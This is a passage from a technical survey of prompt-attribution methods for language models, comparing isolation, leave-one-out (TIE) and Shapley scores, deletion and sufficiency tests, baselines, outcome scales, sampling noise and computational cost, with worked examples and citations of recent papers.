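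The other scores shrink in the same proportion. The Shapley values become 0.313, 0.308 and 0.148, which sum to 0.77, and TIE stays at 0 for each sentence. The selection therefore does not cause the disagreement between the scores.

But the assumption may be wrong, because extra text can make the model answer incorrectly. The example reply reads oddly with #3 alone, and this might make the model fail some questions it answers at the baseline. In the worst case it would fail all 23, and the isolation score of #3 would be 0.21 instead of 0.44. The total effect could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.77. Among the 77 selected questions, accuracy starts at 0 and can only rise, so the published experiment could not have detected a sentence that lowers accuracy on its own.

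Selecting failures can also turn random variation into an apparent gain. The same baseline prompt produced 77 failures in one experiment and 76 in the other, so at least one question changed its result between runs. If the model fails a question by chance at the baseline and then answers it correctly with #1 in the prompt, #1 gets the credit. Questions it answers correctly by chance at the baseline are left out of the data. The effect is probably small here, but it would grow at higher temperatures. Running the baseline again on the selected questions would measure it.

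### Predicting all eight versions of the prompt

We test the last kind of match by adding up the scores of the sentences in each subset to predict its gain. For sentences #1 and #3, the Shapley values give 0.407 + 0.193 = 0.600, but the measured gain is 1.000, so the error is 0.400.

| Sentences kept | Measured gain | Shapley prediction | Isolation prediction | TIE prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
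| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| #1 | 1.000 | 0.407 | 1.000 | 0 |
| #2 | 0.987 | 0.400 | 0.987 | 0 |
| #3 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.571 | 0 |
| #1 and #2 | 1.000 | 0.807 | 1.987 | 0 |
| #1 and #3 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 1.571 | 0 |
| #2 and #3 | 1.000 | 0.593 | 1.558 | 0 |
| all three | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.558 | 0 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 0.320 | 0.459 | 0.820 |

The Shapley value has the smallest error, but its predictions are still off by 32 percentage points on average. No set of three scores could predict every version correctly. Predicting #1 and #2 correctly on their own would require scores of 1.000 and 0.987, and the prediction for the pair would then be 1.987.

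The full set of dividends necessarily has an error of 0, because it uses seven numbers to reproduce the same seven gains we calculated them from. A real test would be to predict the accuracy of versions not used to calculate the scores, as Kang and colleagues did for SPEX.

The ranking of the three scores also depends on how we average the errors. The calculation above gives all eight versions equal weight. On prompts with one sentence, isolation has no error, while the Shapley value has a mean error of 0.519. On prompts with two sentences, the mean error is 0.706 for isolation and 0.333 for the Shapley value. If we count each single-sentence prompt twice, isolation has the lower overall mean error, at 0.334 compared with 0.374 for the Shapley value.

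Adding scores to the baseline puts TIE at a disadvantage, because TIE measures losses from the full prompt. If we instead start with the full prompt's accuracy and subtract the TIE of each missing sentence, the prediction is 1.000 for every version. This is badly wrong for the baseline and off by 0.429 for #3 alone, but almost exactly right for all other versions. TIE's mean error falls from 0.820 to 0.180, which is lower than the Shapley value's 0.320. The Shapley predictions are the same from either starting point because the scores add up to the total effect.

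Isolation improves even more if we cap its predictions at 1.000, the highest possible accuracy. All eight predictions are then correct. The cap works because the sentences overlap so heavily, and it would not help with the AND prompt, where the isolation prediction is too low. So the Shapley value has the lower error in the table only when we predict accuracy by plain addition from the baseline with equal weights.

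### Deleting the top-ranked parts or keeping only those

Measuring every subset usually takes too much computation, so researchers test the ranking instead. In a deletion test, they remove the *k* highest-ranked parts and measure how much performance the model loses. A large loss, called comprehensiveness, suggests that the ranking is good. In a sufficiency test, they keep only the *k* highest-ranked parts, and a small loss suggests that the ranking is good. Many evaluations repeat this for several values of *k* and report the area under the curve of loss against *k*.

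If *R* is the set of top-ranked parts, then

comprehensiveness = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *R*)

sufficiency = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*R*)

Comprehensiveness is the TIE of *R* when *R* is treated as one part. Sufficiency is the total effect minus the isolation score of *R*, so the loss is smallest when the isolation score is highest. When *k* = 1, no ranking can do better than TIE on the deletion test or better than isolation on the sufficiency test.

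In the four-sentence prompt about Anna's and Ben's discounts, two sentences each state Anna's discount in full, and the model needs both of the others to work out Ben's. Isolation ranks Anna's sentences above Ben's, and TIE does the reverse.

| *k* | Loss after deletion, isolation ranking | Loss after deletion, TIE ranking | Accuracy with only the top parts, isolation ranking | Accuracy with only the top parts, TIE ranking |
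|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With *k* = 1, each score outperforms the other on the test built like it. With *k* = 3, the results reverse, and the averages over all three values of *k* are equal. So the built-in advantage is certain only at the top of the ranking, and it matters most in evaluations that stop after a few parts.

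These tests use only the order of the scores. On the Bill Gates prompt, isolation and the Shapley value both rank the sentences #1, #2, #3, so they get the same results on every such test, and those results are the best possible. Keeping only #1 loses nothing, and deleting #1 and #2 loses 33 questions, more than deleting any other pair. Neither test would show that the isolation scores add up to 2.558.

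A ranking can also do well on these tests without identifying what the model normally uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built an image classifier by hand that counts pixels of certain colours, so they knew which pixels mattered. They ranked attribution methods by how well they found those pixels, then compared that ranking with the methods' rankings on the deletion and insertion tests. Insertion adds the top-ranked pixels to an empty image. The correlation was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion.

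They then changed the network so that it reacted unpredictably to colours it wasn't designed to handle, as trained networks may do when given unfamiliar inputs. The correlations fell to 0.47 and 0.02. These figures apply only to this artificial network, but deleting sentences from a prompt can also produce an unfamiliar input.

### Recent tests on language models

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) scored the steps in a model's written reasoning. Their method, AttriCoT, removes each earlier step or piece of the question in turn and measures how much the log-probability of a later step falls. It then fits a linear regression to the results. With only single removals and no penalty on large coefficients, the regression fits exactly, and each coefficient is the TIE of the corresponding step or piece.

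They evaluated the scores by deleting the top-ranked pieces, up to 20% of the total, and measuring the area under the curve of lost log-probability. The comparison covered four reasoning models and five datasets. These are the results for GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, where higher is better:

| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT, single removals | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
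| AttriCoT, single removals and some pairs | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| Thought Anchors, stronger version | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Asking GPT-OSS-120B to rank the pieces, with an example | 135.8 | 142.6 | 62.1 | 72.1 |

Thought Anchors also hides one sentence at a time, but it measures the change in the model's whole distribution over next tokens. AttriCoT measures the log-probability of the text the model wrote, which the deletion test also measures. AttriCoT's lead of 3 to 19% on GSM8K may come partly from this similarity. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the two methods performed almost equally, and Thought Anchors was slightly ahead for Qwen3-8B.

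The results are good evidence that removing text and measuring the effect works better than asking a model which pieces mattered. They do not help choose between TIE and the Shapley value, because Wei and colleagues did not test Shapley or isolation scores. The small gain from removing pairs does not show that joint effects are rare, since a linear regression has no terms for them.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) go further in *Matryoshka Attribution* and train a ranking of a model's internal components for the sufficiency test itself. Each training step picks a random *k*, largely preserves the top *k* components, and replaces most of the activity of the others with activity from a different input. It then adjusts the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which applies a similar test, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up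 1.95.

A selection of components that exactly matched the full model's performance at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the selected components often favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues recognise this as a flaw in the benchmark, because values far above 1 can hide poor results at other sizes. They add a second measure, which is based on how often the model still prefers the right answer and cannot exceed 1.

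*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) compared a deletion test with the requirement that scores add up to the change in output. It applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The scores should in theory meet this requirement, but in a test on 60 questions, the median gap between their sum and the change in output was still 47% of that change after 200 calculation steps. Most of the gap arose because the choice of subnetworks shifted during the calculation.

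The rankings still beat random rankings for 91% of the generated tokens on a deletion test and 78% on an insertion test. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with the advantage over random rankings (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion). Random rankings are easy to beat, but the result shows that scores can put the parts in a useful order even when they don't add up.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reports the least encouraging results for Shapley-based scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed studied GPT-2 small with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained small classifiers to recognise the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution.

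To check the scores, they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2, one at a time, and measured how much each increase changed the model's prediction of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. They compared these effects with SHAP scores averaged over 2,000 reviews.

| Rank correlation with the measured effect | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | 0.256 | 0.279 |
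| Direction of the effect | −0.054 | −0.157 |

Only the correlations for size were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. SHAP and two gradient methods correlated much better with one another (0.42 to 0.80 on the neural network). Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them predicts the effect of an intervention.

The SHAP scores describe the classifiers, while the interventions measure GPT-2, so this is not a clean test of the Shapley formula. A feature can help a classifier recognise sentiment without affecting which word GPT-2 prefers. A linear classifier also has no joint effects, so sharing them equally cannot explain the weak correlations in that column.

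Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. They measured how often a method gave a higher rank to a feature whose activation had changed than to one whose activation had not, where 0.5 is chance. SHAP reached 0.792 when they added a clause with a clear sentiment, but only 0.520 when they deleted a sentiment word. They suggest that deleting a word changes many features, each by too little to detect. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the model usually responded to the missing word.

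### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any attribution method that is both linear and complete (also called efficient) can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. For example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which are both in this class, can fail to show whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output.

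The single-input models *x* and 3*x* − 2*x*² both output 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1. A complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both models, because the only input receives credit for the whole change in output. But if the input rises to 1.1, the first model's output rises to 1.1 and the second's falls to 0.88, so the score can't be used to predict which will happen. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this kind of ambiguity can arise in model classes as rich as neural networks.

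The theorem does not apply directly to a prompt whose parts are either present or absent, since "slightly more" of a sentence has no meaning. But a similar ambiguity arises because the AND and OR prompts have the same Shapley values. Someone who knows only these values can't tell whether deleting a sentence will lower accuracy, which TIE measures directly.

This fits the remedy Bilodeau and colleagues propose, optimising a method directly for the task. Arora and colleagues argue that their trained ranking follows this advice and that the theorem does not cover it. Nguyen points out that the theorem also does not cover Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, because its scores there do not sum as the theorem requires. Isolation and TIE are exempt for the same reason. The exemption only means that this proof of failure does not apply, and isolation scores still do not predict what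 a deletion will do.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a different criticism. It calls the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues unsurprising, arguing that nobody should expect one score per feature to capture a highly complex function. Its own theorems show that single-feature scores also fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. They fail on the similarly simple AND prompt too, because no two scores can predict all its versions by addition. *Sum-of-Parts* recommends scoring groups of features instead, which would represent the AND prompt correctly but would not divide the credit within the pair.

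Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a result in *The Attribution Impossibility* about ranking collinear features, which vary in step with each other. They find that ranking two such features amounts to tossing a coin, and they propose averaging SHAP scores over several models. The Bill Gates experiment avoids collinearity by design. Of the eight versions, two contain both #1 and #2, two only #1, two only #2, and two neither. If Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld had always kept or deleted #1 and #2 together, no formula could have separated their effects.

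## Removal, outcome scale, random answers and cost

Two scores for a prompt are comparable only if they come from the same measurements, as the scores for the Bill Gates prompt do. If one team reports isolation scores and another reports Shapley values, the teams may also have removed the text differently, measured different outcomes or run the model a different number of times.

### What takes the place of a removed sentence

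An experimenter can delete a sentence, mask it with a neutral symbol or replace it with other text. Deletion shortens the prompt and puts words side by side that were previously apart. *LEX-EC* (2026), a method for auditing how language models infer personality from text, avoids this by replacing removed words with an underscore. It also avoids unrelated replacement words, which could bring their own associations. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a dedicated masking token. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces the removed text with copies of the end-of-text token, which keeps every other token in its original position.

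Any of these substitutes might itself affect the model's answer. If underscores replaced the three sentences of the Bill Gates prompt, the model might treat them as missing steps and write out its own. Baseline accuracy would then rise and the total effect would shrink, even though the sentences being scored were the same.

In the example from Sarpong and Commey, the product *x*₁*x*₂ with both inputs equal to 1, moving the baseline changes TIE and the Shapley value as well as the isolation scores:

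| Baseline | Isolation | TIE | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

With the baseline (1, 0), removing *x*₁ replaces 1 with 1 and changes nothing. Only *x*₂ can have an effect, so there is no joint effect to divide and all three scores agree. Two teams could therefore use the same formula and get different scores because they chose different baselines.

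Jumelet and Zuidema found large differences between baselines in RoBERTa, a language model they tested on judging whether sentences are acceptable English. They measured how highly each method ranked the interaction between a word and its grammatical parent, such as a subject and its verb. Random scores would average about 0.5, as in their bracket test. Removing the pair scored 0.757 when a padding token replaced the words, but 0.491 when the replacements came from other sentences.

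A baseline that works for one task may fail for another. For the Shapley interaction index (SII), replacing symbols with zeros was the worst of eight baselines on the bracket language (0.555) but the best of four on English sentences (0.746). Nobody knows how much RoBERTa relies on grammatical parents, though, so a higher result on English is weaker evidence of a good baseline than a higher result on the bracket language.

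Averaging over many replacements avoids dependence on a single one, but the experimenter still has to choose where they come from. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a problem with averaging the model's output over people in the data who share a patient's known values. If each of the patient's measurements is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the patient. The first variable added then gets all the credit, so every variable has the same Shapley value, whatever the model does. Long sentences are rarely repeated word for word, so averaging over real texts that share a sentence would probably cause the same problem.

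### The scale of the outcome

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability 0.1 when neither of two parts is present, 0.2 with either one and 0.4 with both. Each part has these scores:

| Scale | Isolation | Shapley value | TIE | Pair's dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Logarithm of the probability | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Log-odds | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

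Each part doubles the probability, whether or not the other is present. On the log scale, each doubling adds log 2, or about 0.69, so the joint effect is zero and the three scores agree. On the probability scale, the second doubling adds more than the first, which looks like synergy.

Changing the scale can even reverse the sign of a joint effect. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 instead, the pair's dividend is +0.10 on the probability scale and −0.41 on the log scale. TIE is higher than isolation on the probability scale (0.30 versus 0.20) but lower on the log scale (0.69 versus 1.10). Whether parts show "synergy" or "redundancy" therefore depends on the scale, and a report that uses either word should name the scale.

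A single part's isolation score and TIE keep their signs on any scale that preserves the order of the outcomes, because each compares just two prompts. The Shapley value averages several comparisons, so its sign can change from one such scale to another. For example, suppose the probability is 0.1 at the baseline, 0.2 with only the first part, 0.8 with only the second and 0.6 with both. The first part's Shapley value is −0.05 on the probability scale and +0.20 on the log scale.

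The Bill Gates sentences would also still have TIE scores of 0 after any change of scale, since equal accuracies stay equal. But we can't put that table on a log scale, because its baseline accuracy is 0, which has no logarithm.

Accuracy is the natural outcome to measure when the question is how many answers are right. Log-probabilities are convenient for longer responses because they add up over tokens. For example, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses the summed log-probability of a fixed response. On that scale, a fall in probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 counts as much as a fall from 1 to 0.1, even though the response was already very unlikely in the first case.

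### Accuracy near its ceiling

Because accuracy can't exceed 1, the joint dividend of the two sentences in the OR prompt could not have been above −1. More generally, a pair's dividend has to be negative whenever the two parts' separate accuracies add up to more than 1 plus the baseline accuracy. For example, if the baseline is 0.1 and each part alone gives an accuracy of 0.6, the dividend is −0.1 even when the model answers every question correctly with both parts present.

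Log-odds have no upper limit, so they can sometimes distinguish parts that duplicate each other from parts whose combined effect is limited only because probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose each of two parts adds 5 to the log-odds of the right answer, independently of the other. From a baseline probability of 0.10, either part raises the probability to 0.94 and both raise it to 0.9996. The pair's dividend is −0.79 in probability and 0 in log-odds. An experimenter needs the model's token probabilities to make this comparison.

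Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld use "saturation" for negative joint effects between parts that push in the same direction. In their test of BERT, "jolly" and "surprise" each made a film review more positive, but their joint dividend was negative. That alone does not show that the model treats the two words as having the same meaning.

### Answers that change from run to run

Most applications let the model choose its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which Shapley axioms still hold in this case. It omits linearity because it never combines outcomes.

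| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, with a new answer each time a subset comes up | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley value, with one stored answer per subset | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window | no | no | yes |
| TIE | no | yes | yes |

Efficiency depends on terms cancelling when the Shapley values are added. With two sentences, the outcome for the first sentence alone counts +1/2 in that sentence's Shapley value and −1/2 in the other's. If the experimenter runs the model separately for each value, and it answers correctly one time and wrongly the other, the terms don't cancel and the sum is off by 0.5.

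The "yes" entries for symmetry and the null part apply only to measured outcomes. The proofs show that a sentence scores 0 if adding it never changes the measured outcome. With random answers, the measured outcomes will usually differ a little by chance, so even a sentence with no effect on the model's chance of success is likely to get a non-zero score.

Storing one answer for each subset and reusing it restores all three axioms. It also reduces the number of model calls for ten parts from 10,240 to 1,024. But the stored answers are still random, and a second set would give different scores. Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the model is less random than it is. Averaging several answers per subset makes the scores more stable, but it doesn't guarantee an exact total unless the experimenter also reuses the averages.

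Another option is to fix the response in advance and measure its probability under each version of the prompt, as Liaw and colleagues and *DeltaTrace* do. This removes the randomness of sampling, but it measures support for only one wording, so correct answers that are worded differently don't count.

The sliding-window method calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts at a time while the rest stay in the prompt, then averages each part's values over the windows that contain it. A window of one part gives TIE, and a window of all the parts gives the ordinary Shapley value. With a window of two, the Bill Gates sentences score 16.5, 8.25 and 0 questions. These scores add up to less than a third of the 77 questions, partly because #3 appears only in the window where #1 is always present and is enough on its own.

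Naudot and colleagues make an error in the counterexample they use to prove that this method breaks efficiency. They calculate that the scores of the four features add up to 1.25, but they ignore the features outside each window, which their algorithm keeps. Including those features gives a sum of 3.25. This still differs from the total effect of 2, so the method does break efficiency. Their claim about symmetry also holds.

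They also tested the methods on gpt-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0.2. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely disease, with the symptoms as the parts. The outcome was how similar each answer was in meaning to the answer to the full prompt. As the number of symptoms varied, Shapley values from stored answers stayed closest to those from new answers, while TIE's agreement with them fluctuated more.

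This was a small illustration with one model, and it measured every method by its agreement with the Shapley value, so it can't show which score describes the model best. The comparison used cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the scores, so it could not detect a wrong total.

### Noise in joint effects

Random errors matter more for joint effects because a dividend combines more measurements. For a group of *s* parts, the formula adds and subtracts 2ˢ accuracies, including the baseline. If their errors are independent and equally large, the dividend's error is 2^(s/2) times that of one accuracy.

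Suppose each accuracy has a standard error of 0.05, which is typical of 100 independent answers when about half are right:

| Quantity | Accuracies combined | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation score or TIE of one part | 2 | 0.07 |
| Dividend of a pair | 4 | 0.10 |
| Dividend of three parts | 8 | 0.14 |
| Dividend of five parts | 32 | 0.28 |
| Dividend of ten parts | 1,024 | 1.60 |

Estimating a pair's dividend as precisely as an isolation score takes twice as many answers per version of the prompt. The dividend of a group of ten parts takes 512 times as many. Asking the same questions in every version helps, because a hard question tends to lower accuracy in all of them and some of that variation cancels.

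The Shapley value is less sensitive to this noise, even though it includes every dividend. With three parts, it combines eight accuracies, but none has a weight above 1/3, and its standard error is 0.04. Part of this advantage comes from more data, since TIE needs only four versions of the prompt for three parts. Running each of those four twice would lower TIE's standard error from 0.07 to 0.05.

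### The number of model calls

With 20 parts and 100 questions, isolation or TIE takes 2,100 model calls, and calculating exact Shapley values takes about 105 million. Sarpong and Commey describe this exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond 20 features.

The usual solution is to average a part's gains over a random sample of orders. The estimate is correct on average, but halving its error takes four times as many orders. For 20 parts, 100 orders require at most 1,902 versions of the prompt, because all orders share the baseline and the full prompt.

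Telling apart parts with similar Shapley values can take many random orders. On the Bill Gates prompt, the gain from #1 ranges from 0 to 77 questions depending on the order, so its estimated Shapley value has a standard error of about 0.04 after 100 random orders. The true values of #1 and #2 differ by 0.007. It would take about 68,000 random orders for that difference to reach two standard errors, whereas the eight accuracies give both values exactly. For small prompts, measuring every subset takes less computation and is more precise.

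KernelSHAP, one of the methods in the SHAP package, samples subsets instead of orders. It fits one score to each part so that the sums of the scores predict the measured outcomes as closely as possible and match the outcomes for the baseline and the full prompt exactly. Subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full get the most weight. If every subset is included, the best-fitting scores are the Shapley values, but a sample of subsets gives only an approximation. For three sentences, the six versions between the baseline and the full prompt have equal weight, so 0.407, 0.400 and 0.193 predict those six accuracies with the smallest squared error possible for scores that add up to 1.000.

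SPEX and ProxySPEX save calls in a different way, by assuming that few interactions are large.

### Leave-one-out scores from fewer calls

Even TIE takes a lot of compute when every token is a separate part, because a prompt of 100,000 tokens needs 100,001 model calls. Liaw and colleagues estimate all the leave-one-out scores from far fewer calls by letting tokens be partly removed. Each token has a weight between 0 (kept) and 1 (removed), which controls how strongly the model's attention to that token is blocked.

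The outcome is then a smooth function of the weights, and its Taylor expansion around the full prompt describes what happens as tokens fade out. The first-order terms describe small changes, and the higher-order terms correct them for complete removal. The method has four steps:

1. It calculates the outcome for the full prompt and the first-order effect of every token. One backward pass through the network, as used in training, is enough for this.
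2. It chooses random directions in which to change all the weights at once, and measures how the first-order effects change along each direction. Each direction provides information about the higher-order terms of every token.
3. It averages these estimates after dropping the most extreme ones, and also estimates how uncertain each token's score is.
4. It removes the most uncertain tokens one at a time and measures their scores directly.

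For a fixed probability of success, the number of calls is proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, where ε sets the size of the error. This formula does not depend on prompt length, though the number of calls never needs to exceed the number of tokens by more than a constant factor. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.05 takes about 2.3 times as many calls. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

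The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, which requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly. Let *T*ᵣ be the list of all coefficients of order *r*, and ‖*T*ᵣ‖ the square root of the sum of their squares. The function is stable if, for every positive number *B* and every order *r*,

‖*T*ᵣ‖ ≤ α(*B*)/*B*ʳ

The guarantee uses *B* = 4, so the limit on the coefficients falls by a factor of four with each order. All the estimates are then within ε × α(4) of the true scores, with a probability the experimenter chooses. The method saves calls on long prompts only if α(4) stays small as the prompt grows.

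This is a substantial restriction. For *r* = 1, it limits the sum of the squared first-order effects, so only a few tokens can have large ones. A longer version of the AND prompt could have 100 parts, all necessary, with an outcome equal to the product of the fractions of each part that remain. Every part would have a first-order effect of −1, so α(4) would have to be at least 4 × √100 = 40. The guaranteed error would be at least 40 times ε, and most of the saving would disappear.

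The formula also leaves out the computation needed for each call, which is more than for an ordinary run because the method calculates derivatives of several orders. The method needs access to the network's internals, so nobody outside OpenAI could have used it on gpt-3.5-turbo. The scores describe the effect of blocking tokens rather than deleting them. Liaw and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to partly remove a token, and that some ways of doing so will not satisfy stability.

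They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 12 short passages and a question about the colour that a heat-sensitive coating turns. Only the seventh passage contained the answer. It had the largest first-order effect, so they measured its score directly and estimated the other 11 scores from eight random directions. They repeated the estimation 128 times. With the seventh passage kept in the prompt, the estimated size of the coefficients fell over the four orders they examined, which is a condition for stability. The estimates also varied less than those from an earlier method that used the same number of directions.

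Liaw and colleagues call these experiments "extremely minimal" and say that measuring all 12 scores directly may be faster. Four orders on one prompt can't show that long prompts are stable, and the test had no overlap because the answer was in a single passage.
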